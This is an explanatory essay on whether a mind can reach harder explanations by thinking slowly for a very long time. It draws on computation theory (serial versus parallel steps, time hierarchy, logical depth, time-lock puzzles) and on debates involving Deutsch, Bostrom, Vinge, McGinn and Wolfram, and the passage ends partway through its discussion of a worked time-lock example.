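# Can a mind become far more capable by thinking slowly for a very long time?

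## What does it mean to think slowly but for a long time?

People solve some problems in one sitting and work on others for years. A mathematician who spends five years on a proof has a brain that runs no faster than anyone else's, but over those years it carries out far more steps than it could during a conversation, and the mathematician can write down each result and build on it the next day. This suggests that minds in general can spread their computation over months or years and reach explanations that are too complex for them to find in real time.

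Brains can already do a lot in real time. A professional tennis player can follow a serve of up to 160 miles per hour, move to the right spot and return the ball within a few hundred milliseconds (*Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient*, Nautilus). The claim is that thinking for a long time adds to what brains can do, and some people take this claim very far. In the online discussion *Why do people think humans are stupid*, one commenter argued that some concepts are too large for human working memory, but that an intelligent and motivated person with pen and paper or a laptop could grasp anything, given enough time. Another participant asked whether this was true of a person with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. Whether time can substitute for ability depends on what the extra time supplies.

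### Five quantities behind the word "speed"

To compare a fast thinker with one that thinks slowly for a long time, we need a unit of thought. The theory of computing has one, the step. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the digital computer by comparing it to a human clerk who follows fixed rules from a book and has an unlimited supply of paper. The Turing machine is a simplified, abstract model of such a clerk. It has a tape divided into cells, each with room for one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. At each step, the head reads the symbol in its cell. Depending on that symbol and the machine's current internal state, a table of rules either stops the machine or determines what the head writes, whether it moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next.

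This is enough to carry out any algorithm that a modern computer can run. A machine that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, has the property of universality. Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each new task. (Whether universality in computing also means that any mind could understand anything is a further dispute.)

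Once thought comes in steps, loose talk of a "fast" or "powerful" mind turns out to cover five different quantities:

- **Steps per second**, the rate at which the mind works.
- **Duration**, the time it keeps working.
- **Total steps**, everything it does in that time, added up over all the parts that work at once.
- **The longest serial chain**, the longest run of steps in which each one needs the result of the one before.
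- **Memory**, the amount of information it can hold and get back.

Computation is parallel when many processors or minds take steps at the same time, and serial when the steps have to follow one another. If *p* processors each take *r* steps per second for *t* seconds, they take *p* × *r* × *t* steps in total, but no serial chain can be longer than *r* × *t* steps. Adding processors therefore increases the total number of steps but not the maximum length of a serial chain.

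*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, the player can fill many blanks independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the player has to work through a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may take the same total number of steps, but extra people would only speed up the stack.

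If a job has *W* steps in total and its longest serial chain has *D* steps, *p* processors need at least *W*/*p* rounds and at least *D* rounds to finish it. A good schedule needs no more than about *W*/*p* + *D*. For a job of a million steps whose longest chain is 1,000, a thousand processors with a good schedule finish in at most about 2,000 rounds, and a million processors still need at least 1,000. If the longest chain is itself a million steps, a second processor doesn't help, and the only ways to finish sooner are to take each step faster or to find a different method.

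We know less about how often the last case arises than the Sudoku example suggests. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of manageable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows much more slowly than the size of the problem. Complexity theorists generally believe that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it. The classification also concerns only a problem's hardest cases. A parallel method may still handle most cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer.

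Memory is separate from thinking time. Turing measured it in what we now call bits, by taking the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in. The Manchester computer of 1950 had about 165,000 bits. A clerk with 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines of 30 digits, has about three times as many. The clerk can increase that figure by adding paper, but not by working longer.

### A century of thought in an hour

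A century contains 876,600 hours, so a mind that thinks at normal speed for a century takes as many steps as a mind of the same design that runs about 877,000 times faster for one hour.

Rough figures for a human brain show which of the five quantities change. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* concludes that 10^15 arithmetic operations per second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, though the brain itself may do more or less. The brain spreads its work over a vast number of neurons at once. A single neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can perform perhaps a hundred steps per second that each depend on the one before.

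| | One second at normal speed | A century at normal speed | One hour at a speedup of 876,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | 10^15 | 10^15 | 8.8 × 10^20 |
| Duration in seconds | 1 | 3.2 × 10^9 | 3,600 |
| Total steps | 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Longest serial chain | about 100 | about 3 × 10^11 | about 3 × 10^11 |
| Memory | the same | the same | the same |

A mind that thinks for a century and one that does the same thinking in an hour differ only in speed and duration. If both start with the same knowledge and receive the same information at the same point in their reasoning, they have the same thoughts in the same order and reach the same answer, including any mistakes. Similarly, Alan Turing estimated that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned in the nineteenth century but never completed, would have been about 100 times slower than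 the Manchester machine. He still regarded the two as able to compute the same things.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same arithmetic in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom imagined a computer emulation of a brain that could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon at 10,000 times normal speed, or do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day at a million times normal speed. Both figures are about right. A four-hour afternoon at the lower speed is equivalent to about four and a half years, and a thousand years of work at the higher speed takes just under nine hours. He also wrote that the faster of two friends would see a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours". This is somewhat too long, because a one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds, which is an hour and a quarter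 for a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed.

The teacup does show that the equivalence breaks down when the thinkers depend on the outside world. Suppose both need the result of an experiment that takes a week. For the century-long thinker, a week is a small delay. The thinker with the speedup of 877,000 would have to wait for what feels like 16,800 years or go on without the result. The slow mind can also read other people's discoveries as they appear over the century, while the fast mind gets only an hour's worth of news. But the fast mind can meet a deadline, which matters a great deal when time is short. A human who needs a century for a problem also has to live long enough to finish it or hand it on to somebody who will not start with the same knowledge.

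### What time can imitate

Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could far surpass human minds, and extra time relates differently to each. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A slow mind can do the same work by thinking for longer, as the table shows, provided the problem doesn't change in the meantime.

In *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo define a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. One patient mind can imitate a group by doing each member's share in turn. A thousand researchers who work for a year take about as many steps as one researcher who works for a thousand years. The lone researcher loses no time in meetings, but needs enough memory or notes to keep track of a thousand lines of work. A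 group is worse at imitating a single mind, because it cannot divide up a chain of steps that must be done in order. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

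The summary concludes from such cases that a comparable fast mind can do anything a collective can do, at least as well. It considers the objection that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, and answers that a single fast system could adopt different approaches at different times. This answer is convincing for a system that somebody can reconfigure at will, but weaker for a person. A researcher who thought for a thousand years would still have started from one education and one set of habits, and might not notice which assumption to drop.

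Quality superintelligence is the difficult case. *Superintelligence 5* describes it as a mind that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans "just can't in practice", though it need not be faster at the things humans can do. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals. Extra time lets a mind take more steps of the kind it already takes, and it is not obvious that any number of them would amount to a better kind of thinking.

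More time can sometimes make up for a worse method, but the time needed may be very long. Sorting a list of *n* items by comparing every item with every other takes about *n*² steps, while a good method takes about *n* log₂ *n*. The crude method therefore takes about 100 times as long for a thousand items, 50,000 times as long for a million, and over 30 million times as long for a billion. A thinker using it would still finish in all three cases, but no single speedup would let them match one using the good method, because the gap grows with the size of the list. Unlike greater speed, which shortens every task by the same factor, better thinking makes some hopeless tasks easy and hardly changes others.

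### Complexity and tokens

The word "complex" in the original claim also needs clarifying. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, since a one-line program prints it. The record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The first million digits of pi look as disorderly as the coin tosses, but a short program computes them, so their complexity is low. That program takes much longer to run than the one that prints zeros, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time.

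An explanation can therefore be out of a quick thinker's reach for two unrelated reasons. It may be too long to hold in memory, or it may be short but take a great many steps to find, which requires time. A person who cannot find an explanation in an afternoon often cannot tell whether they need more memory or more time.

Thinking is easier to measure in AI systems because their computation comes in countable units. A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, each often a word or part of a word. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses on a problem after training. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written before the answer, or by producing many separate answers from which it or someone else picks one.

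Two ways of running a model can use the same amount of computation and still differ in depth. Imagine a model with 100 layers, each of which needs the output of the layer below. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of connected reasoning, the longest serial chain can run to a million layers. If it writes 100 separate answers of 100 tokens each, also 10,000 tokens in total, no chain is longer than 10,000 layers. Liu and colleagues attribute the success of chain of thought to the serial steps it adds, and they object that researchers commonly report computation as a single number, which doesn't show how much of it was serial.

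The same ambiguity affects comparisons between brains and machines. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* rightly points out that a chip's billions of ticks per second are not billions of thoughts. A language model of the time needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token, so a brain performing 10^15 operations per second could have run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. The essay concludes that machine learning models did not, in any meaningful sense, think faster than people. But this comparison counts total operations and ignores how many must happen in sequence. A brain can perform only about a hundred dependent steps per second, so it could run a single line of text through a 100-layer model at roughly one token per second, however many other lines it handled in parallel. Whether the brain or the model is faster therefore depends on whether the problem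 needs many parallel steps or a long chain of dependent ones.

The claim about slow thinking therefore raises two questions. The first is whether a mind can find explanations in ten years that it could not have found in a day, and whether there are others it would never find. The second is how much each extra unit of time adds, such as whether the tenth year brings as much as the first. Showing that a mind can find more explanations with more time would not show how much each year adds. The physicist David Deutsch told Patel, in the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, that only speed and memory capacity limit which programs human brains can run. He also mentioned the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a given set of cities. A person with enough paper could in principle solve it for any number of cities, but for many sets of cities the work would outlast the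 universe.

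## Could any mind understand anything if it had enough time?

David Deutsch thinks that human beings can understand anything that any mind can understand. If he is right, a person who works for long enough can reach every explanation open to a faster or better-equipped mind. He made the case in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and defended it in his interview with Patel. The argument runs as follows:

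1. A general-purpose computer can reproduce whatever a physical object does, given enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is a general-purpose computer, so it can run any program that another mind runs.
3. People are universal explainers, which means that they can create any explanation that it is possible to create.
4. Minds of this kind therefore differ only in their speed, their memory and what they have learned so far.

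### Brains as computers

The claim about physical objects is the best supported. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch called the universality of computation a deep property of the laws of physics. He told the podcaster Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that he had proved it, assuming quantum theory is true. A better theory of physics could still overturn the result, but physicists know of no process that violates it. In an earlier conversation with Naval (2024), *The Deutsch Files II*, Deutsch said that aliens arriving from Alpha Centauri might have computers with more speed and memory than ours, but those computers could not compute anything that ours can't.

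This alone doesn't make the brain a universal computer. A computer can emulate a tree too, and Deutsch agreed with Naval and his co-host that a tree is not a general-purpose computer. Turing's rule-following clerk provides better evidence. Mathematicians have found universal machines with fewer than 30 rules. Anyone who can follow those rules without mistakes, with unlimited paper and time, can carry out any computation.

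Without paper, a person can do much less. Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), estimates that adults can hold perhaps five to seven items in working memory, and gives this as one reason why people generally can't run code in their heads. The person and the paper are therefore universal only together, and only until the memory runs out.

Deutsch also considered whether some thoughts need special hardware. He told Patel that if one part of the brain produced mathematical insight and someone were born without it, an artificial device could replace it by computing which signals it would send and which chemicals it would adjust. This is plausible, but the person in his example gets a new part. Someone given only more time could work out the missing signals on paper and still not have the insight.

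### Following a program without understanding it

Running a program and understanding it can come apart. A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, illustrated this with the Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers and has three rules:

- A(0, *n*) = *n* + 1
- A(*m*, 0) = A(*m* − 1, 1), if *m* is above zero
- A(*m*, *n*) = A(*m* − 1, A(*m*, *n* − 1)), if both are above zero

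A child who can add one and follow instructions could use these rules to work out that A(2, 3) is 9. But A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and the digits of A(5, 5) wouldn't fit in the observable universe. The participant said that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably compute A(5, 5), but still couldn't tell himself a story about the result. Without running the procedure on any large number, though, a mathematician can understand why it always ends.

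The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Another participant used this to challenge a remark of Einstein's that Deutsch quotes, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If Einstein relied on pencil and paper for part of the work, perhaps only the whole system understood the result. The same participant answered that Einstein took the important points back into his head and could reason further with them. The person in the Chinese room never does this, however long the work goes on.

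Deutsch distinguishes computing from understanding. He wrote that machines capable of real thought would be general-purpose explainers, but called this "my guess". He would not have needed to guess if being a universal computer were enough to make a machine a general-purpose explainer. An ordinary laptop is a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, and it explains nothing until somebody gives it a suitable program.

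### The program that finds explanations

Deutsch's argument therefore depends on people having a program that can create any explanation, and nobody knows what that program is. He told Naval that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence, a machine that could think about anything a person can, without a theory of what it is. The same applies to human intelligence, so the claim that people are universal explainers is a conjecture. Deutsch supports it with two main arguments.

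In one argument, Deutsch compares human thought with biological evolution. Evolution can only make small changes, and every intermediate organism has to survive. It could not produce an animal that deflects asteroids, because asteroids strike once in several million years and half a deflection system is of no use in the meantime. An engineer can propose a new tail for an aeroplane in one sentence and criticise the idea without building and crashing aeroplanes to test it. Deutsch concluded that "we can get to any idea". The comparison shows that people can reach many ideas that evolution never could, but not that they can reach every idea. It also shows that more time can do little for a restricted method. Deutsch said that when researchers simulate evolution on computers, the simulated organisms improve for a while and then stop.

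Deutsch's other argument is a reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answered that if Rees means we lack speed or memory, computers can supply them. If Rees means something that no machine could supply, he is saying that the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural. But a subject can be beyond one mind and explicable to another without being supernatural. Cats can't learn algebra, for example. Deutsch would say that cats can't explain anything at all, but this assumes that the ability to explain has no levels above ours. A mind that could create many explanations but not others seems at least conceivable.

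Human prehistory also suggests that time may not be enough. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) argues that our ancestors could already think and create knowledge before modern humans appeared, since copying complicated skills such as making fire required them to guess the purpose of each other's actions. Yet they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, which Deutsch blames on cultures that trained children to dread anything new. If he is right, minds with full human potential can discover almost nothing in an immense amount of time because they have learned not to look for new ideas.

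### Why some people understand more than others

Patel asked whether everyone could explain what the cleverest people can. He said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, which meant they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing.

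Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, the difference is in software, meaning a person's ideas and ways of thinking. Brett Hall, who has interviewed him on other occasions, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. A person who thinks in terms of pride and fear rather than logic could come to understand quantum computing, but would first have to learn a large part of our culture.

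Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, and that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Deutsch suggested that researchers may have missed the real cause. For instance, adults might respond to some trait that identical twins share, and how they treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half might affect its IQ. He gave no evidence for this, and the effect would have to work in much the same way in separate families. He also ruled out hardware as the cause of poor literacy because so many people have the problem, but an inherited trait can be common.

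The twin studies weaken Deutsch's main argument less than they weaken these replies. Under that argument, minds can still differ in speed and memory, and people could inherit such differences. IQ tests also measure what someone can do in an hour or two, not what they could learn in a century. Deutsch could accept that some people learn more slowly because of their brains and still hold that they would eventually understand the same things, though some might need much longer than a human lifetime.

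### Are some thoughts closed to us?

The philosopher Colin McGinn believes that we will never solve some problems, however long we work on them. His examples are the relation between mind and body, the nature of the self, and free will. He thinks each has a natural, scientific answer that human minds cannot reach, a condition philosophers call cognitive closure. The linguist Noam Chomsky has defended a similar view with the example of a rat, which can learn its way through many mazes but, however much time it has, cannot learn one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction.

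In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply that McGinn confuses two limits. A mind might be unable to represent the right answer at all, or it might be able to represent the answer without grasping it psychologically. They argue that an ambiguity in the word "understanding" leads McGinn to infer the first limit from the second. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019) later call the ability to represent an answer representational access and the ability to grasp it imaginative understanding. Scientists with representational access can develop an accurate theory, and those who also have imaginative understanding find it immediately intuitive.

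Quantum mechanics is a good test of this distinction. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that physicists accept the theory because it works, not because it makes sense to them. It also objects that natural selection designed our brains for reproducing, not for understanding black holes. On Vlerick and Boudry's account, physicists can represent the quantum world extremely well even if most of them can't picture it. Deutsch goes further and says the theory makes perfect sense if every possible outcome happens in some universe. The article answers that very few other physicists find this compelling.

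Time probably helps more with representing an answer than with grasping it at a glance. People can write out a theory line by line and divide a proof that is too long to hold in anyone's head into parts, while an intuition has to fit into one head at one moment. Long practice can make unfamiliar ideas feel natural, but we have less reason to expect this to work for every idea.

People can also make tools. As Boudry wrote in The Conversation's *Human intelligence*, our instruments detect X-rays and gravitational waves, which our senses cannot. *The end of science?* extends this to tools for thinking, and argues that people can combine them without end. Anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery should therefore show that no combination of tools would bring us closer to a solution. This is a fair answer to McGinn's confidence, but nobody could check every combination, and failing to prove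 that a problem is permanently beyond us does not show that we could solve it.

Deutsch similarly told Patel that anyone who declares something impossible owes an explanation of why, as mathematicians have given for propositions that no procedure can decide. Even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, he said, physicists could write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties. They would still have the explanation, even though they couldn't make some predictions. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes his broader claim that "Nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery." That claim is harder to test, because a critic who named a permanent mystery would still have to show that it was worth understanding.

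### A thousand years as a dog

The best-known argument that time is not enough comes from Vinge (1993), who asked readers of *The Coming Technological Singularity* to imagine a dog's mind sped up enormously: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks like a human but faster, and expected "strong superhumanity" to involve much more than speed. He added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

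Deutsch could agree with all of this. He told Patel that a dog stuck in a bush shakes itself until it gets out, because it has no concept of making things briefly worse to escape. He also guessed that an ape's brain could hold a human mind, but only after intricate changes to its neurons, which is close to Vinge's rewiring. Deutsch and Vinge disagree about whether another mind could be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond the dog's.

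The dog's main handicap is that its thoughts don't accumulate. Wolfram notes that dogs seem to understand isolated words, while people combine words into an unlimited range of meanings. He argues that language also helps a single brain keep its own thoughts. The detailed activity of the brain is always changing, so to return to a thought, a thinker has to put it into some stable form, such as a concept with a name. A dog that lived for centuries would have no good way to return to a useful idea it had a century earlier.

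Writing makes the difference much larger. Somebody with a notebook can stop halfway through a calculation, check an old result, or continue from a point that another person reached before they were born. People can also invent better notation, instruments and computers, and use each to make the next. A review of *The Beginning of Infinity* by Fourmilab says that humans can explain everything either by persisting with conjecture and criticism or by building the necessary tools. It counts our "intellectually transcendent" descendants among the possible tools. Including them stretches the claim considerably, since they might understand things that we never could.

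Language and notebooks don't guarantee success either. Suppose a capable person solves a hard problem in a month, while a less capable person has failed at it for 20 years. Few people would bet on the second person succeeding by year 40. Another 20 years would only double the time spent, which has already doubled almost eight times since the first month. If every doubling has the same chance of success, and we have no idea beforehand how large that chance is, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next doubling about one chance in ten.

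By the same rule, though, somebody who had failed for 100 months and could continue until month 10,000, more than 800 years in all, would have a little under an even chance of succeeding. Nobody has lived long enough to test this. The chance might also fall with each doubling, as it would for a person who had already tried every approach they could think of. So the bet against year 40 is sensible, but we can learn little from it about what a person could do in a millennium.

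### Would a bigger brain help?

Wolfram agrees that computation in general does not separate minds, because even very simple systems can compute in ways as sophisticated as any other. He thinks brains survive by finding shortcuts. For many systems, the only general way to learn what will happen is to run through every step, a property he calls computational irreducibility. Such systems always contain some regularities that let a mind skip ahead, and our concepts and scientific laws describe some of these. A bigger brain could keep more of these regularities in mind and build further abstractions on top of them.

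Whether more time can replace a bigger brain is less clear. Wolfram suspects that reaching higher abstractions takes both education and intrinsic ability. Users of his programming language typically spend months or years on particular cases before they can handle a more general construct, and they usually advance only one level at a time. Some ideas that once seemed obscure now require only education to understand. But most people still find combinators, a very abstract way of writing computations, almost impenetrable after more than a century, and he suspects that they are beyond all brain-like systems. These are one designer's impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that people can grasp some abstractions given enough time and may never grasp others.

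He compares a person listening to a much bigger brain with a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and catches only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a person, unlike the dog, can ask what an unfamiliar word means, write down the answer, and ask about the words in the answer. But this might take longer than a human lifetime, and the person might still never see why the ideas belong together.

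### What universality leaves open

Suppose another mind has an explanation that no human has found. If that mind is a physical process, some program would emulate it, and a person with enough paper could run the program by hand. If one second of its thinking takes about 10^15 operations, as in a human brain, a person performing one operation per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce it. They would first have to obtain the program, and after running it they might understand the explanation no better than the person in the Chinese room understands Chinese.

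A person who looked for the explanation directly might find it much sooner, or might not find it at all. Deutsch describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively, and his argument includes no estimate of how long the search will take. Universality in computing does not show that people already have a program that finds every explanation. Deutsch told Patel that unlimited horizons do not guarantee that "we will get anywhere".

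## What can long computation reach that short computation cannot?

Deutsch cannot say how long the search for an explanation will take, but computer scientists have proved that some problems need long computations whatever method the thinker uses. They have also defined what it means for a single object to have taken a lot of computation to make.

### Problems that need more time

The central result is the time hierarchy theorem. According to this theorem, a large enough increase in the time limit always lets computers solve some yes-or-no problems that no program could solve within the old limit. The limit is a number of steps that grows with *n*, the length of the question. Let DTIME(*f*(*n*)) be the set of problems that some program can solve in about *f*(*n*) steps for every question of length *n*. Then

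DTIME(*f*(*n*)) ⊊ DTIME(*g*(*n*)) if *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*) ÷ *g*(*n*) approaches zero as *n* grows.

The symbol ⊊ means that the second set contains everything in the first and more. This version applies to Turing machines with several tapes. It requires *f*(*n*) to be at least *n*, and *g*(*n*) to be a limit that a machine can track without exceeding it. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives the example of problems that a computer can solve in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in about *n*². For a question a million symbols long, the larger limit allows roughly 400 times as many steps.

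The proof uses a program, D, whose input is the text of some program P followed by any amount of padding. D runs P on that same input for up to *g*(*n*) steps. If P has answered by then, D gives the opposite answer. If not, D answers no. Suppose P always finishes within *f*(*n*) steps. Simulating P takes extra steps, so D needs about *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*) steps to run it to the end. With enough padding, *n* is large enough that this is less than *g*(*n*), so D gets P's answer and outputs the opposite. Every program that finishes within *f*(*n*) steps therefore gives a different answer from D on at least one input, so none of them solves the same problem as D.

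We can then take *g*(*n*) as the old limit and repeat the argument, so there is no point beyond which more thinking time stops being useful. But a modest increase may not add any new problems to the set. Raising the time limit tenfold adds none, because a machine with more symbols and more rules can do ten of the old steps in one. Better hardware can also save more than a constant factor. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of checking whether a word reads the same backwards, which takes about *n*² steps on a machine with one tape and about *n* on a machine with two. Extra tapes can't bring more than this kind of quadratic saving.

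The theorem has limited bearing on explanations. D's problem is artificial, and a program can fail to solve it by getting a few rare questions wrong. More importantly, the theorem concerns infinite families of questions, while a scientist usually wants one particular explanation. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for any single answer is one that just prints it. Similarly, somebody could in principle guess the explanation and write it down in a minute. To show that an explanation needs long thought, we have to find a way to discount lucky guesses.

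### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, treats programs as rival explanations of the object they produce. A program that contains the whole object and prints it is fast but explains nothing. A much shorter program requires fewer assumptions, so it is a more plausible account of where the object came from. An object's logical depth is the running time needed to produce it from a program of nearly the shortest possible length.

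Bennett's later post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives the exact definition. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. Those *s* bits are ad hoc assumptions, which a thinker who produces the object that quickly must have got by luck or with help.

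In the earlier paper, Bennett expresses the same idea with a monkey that types random programs on a keyboard with two keys. If an object is *d*-deep with 20 bits of confidence, then among all the occasions on which the monkey's programs produce it, fewer than one in a million take *d* steps or less. He compares three kinds of string:

| A million digits | Kolmogorov complexity | Shortest known kind of program | Logical depth |
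|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | very low | prints 0 a million times | shallow |
| Coin tosses | about a million bits | contains the string and prints it | shallow |
| The second million digits of pi | low | computes two million digits and discards half | possibly deep |

The zeros and the coin tosses are at opposite extremes of Kolmogorov complexity, but both are shallow, because their shortest programs are also fast. The digits of pi might be deep, because the known short programs for them require substantial computation. Nobody has proved this, and someone might still find a much faster short program. Even the known programs can calculate two million digits in seconds on a modern computer, so the digits are not very deep by the standards of a year's thinking.

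Computing for a long time does not by itself make the result deep. A short program can calculate for a year and then print a thousand zeros, but Delahaye and Vidal (2016) explain in *Organized Complexity* that the zeros are not deep, because an even shorter program prints them immediately. Similarly, Bennett points out that a rock can contain clear evidence that it is a billion years old and still be shallow, if a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly. By this measure, a person who repeats the same routine for 40 years might gain little depth from it.

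By Bennett's slow-growth law, a fast process has only a small probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. To see why, suppose that *x* is shallow, so that it has a fast program with little redundancy, and that a fast procedure with a short description turns *x* into *y*. Together they form a fast program for *y*. If *y* were deep, this combined program would be much longer than necessary. The procedure is too short to account for much of the excess, so most of it would have to be in the program for *x*, which contradicts the assumption that this program has little redundancy. A process that tosses coins could still produce a deep object by luck, but each extra bit of significance roughly halves the chance.

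The law allows fast work on materials that are already deep. In Bennett's example, a single bacterium in a flask of sterile nutrient can quickly fill it with descendants, and the full flask is only slightly more complex than the bacterium. Without that first cell, filling the flask with bacteria would take something like the whole evolution of life. Similarly, a student can learn in one term a theory that took two centuries to develop, because other people have already done the slow thinking and the textbook contains their results.

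### Why depth is hard to measure

Nobody can write a program that calculates the depth of every object. To know that a string is shallow, we would have to rule out a much shorter program that produces it, and such a program might need to run for longer than anyone has waited. No general method can predict whether it will ever finish. Bennett considers this a normal condition of science, in which anything we have not yet understood looks more random and less deep than it is. So a researcher who sees no pattern in some data cannot be sure whether another ten years would reveal one.

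We can prove that deep strings exist. Bennett describes a program that runs every possible computation for up to 2^*N* steps and prints the first string of *N* bits that those computations are very unlikely to produce. That string is 2^*N*-deep by construction. However, the argument only works if *N* is at least a few thousand, and the program would take far longer than 2^*N* steps, so no physical computer could run it.

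Antunes and co-authors show that a slight change in the significance level, which sets how much luck we allow, can also change an object's logical depth drastically. Doty and Moser define more manageable versions of depth in *Feasible Depth*. In one, a sequence is deep if a simple machine with more internal states can reconstruct it from a much shorter input than a machine with fewer states can. Doty and Moser prove a slow-growth law for this version too, though it concerns machines much weaker than a general-purpose computer.

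A deep object need not be useful. Doty and Moser describe depth as a measure of useful information, but the proof they cite shows only that any sequence that helps solve a wide enough range of other problems must be deep. Bennett once found the pull-tab of a beer can and remarked that it was worthless but still deep, since it could hardly exist without the whole history of life and technology behind it. In his post, he calls a deep object "wise" if it makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects easy to produce.

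Depth also has nothing to do with truth. A thousand years of planetary positions, carefully calculated from a false theory, could be as deep as the correct ones. At most, the theory of depth shows that if a true explanation is deep, anyone who starts from shallow materials will need either a long computation or a great deal of luck to find it.

### Work that many thinkers cannot share

Logical depth counts steps but does not show whether many minds could divide them up and work in parallel. In "The Serial Scaling Hypothesis," Liu and colleagues argue that for many important problems in reasoning, decision making and the prediction of physical systems, more parallel computation is not enough, and progress requires longer chains of steps that depend on earlier ones.

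The standard example of a problem that seems to require many steps in sequence is the circuit value problem. The task is to find the final output of a network of logic gates, in which each gate combines the yes-or-no outputs of earlier gates. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order. Computer scientists have shown how to translate every problem that a computer can solve in reasonable time into a problem of this kind, so a fast parallel method for circuits would give one for all of them. Most experts think no such method exists.

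Liu and colleagues expect the same difficulty with colliding particles, because billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can simulate any computer. They also expect it with mathematical questions, since even in a school exercise some sums depend on the results of others. This second example is less convincing, because the theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, and a school exercise may have a chain of only five or ten steps.

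A step-by-step process may have a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Zwirn and Delahaye study rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the last. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Computing every row from a single black cell to row *n* takes about *n*² updates. But row 1,024 has only two black cells, one at each end, and anyone who knows this can write it down without computing the 1,023 rows in between. For Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, nobody has found such a shortcut or proved that none exists.

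Thinkers working in parallel can always replace a long chain of computation, but they may need far more total computation to do it. For example, if a calculation has 100 intermediate yes-or-no results, each member of a crowd could guess all 100 and then check every step of their guess at the same time. If exactly one guess is right, the crowd needs about 10^30 members to cover all the possibilities. Liu and colleagues accept that such trade-offs exist and reasonably count them as inefficient. They also acknowledge that their hypothesis matters less for the hardest problems. Where the only known method is to search through an exponential number of candidates, the total amount of computation becomes the obstacle long before the length of the chain does.

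### A puzzle made of 80 trillion steps

In *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (1996), the cryptographers Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed a problem to be serial. They wanted to lock a message so that nobody could read it until a certain amount of computing time had passed, no matter how many computers the reader had.

The puzzle's maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and chooses a number of steps, *t*. The solver has to find the remainder when 2^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, and this remainder unlocks the message. The way to do it is to start with 2, square it, keep only the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeat this *t* times. With *p* = 11, *q* = 23 and *t* = 10, for example, *n* is 253 and the numbers run

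2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71.

The answer is 71. A second solver could not start from 236 while the first was still working on 16, because nobody knows 236 will come up until they have done the earlier squarings.

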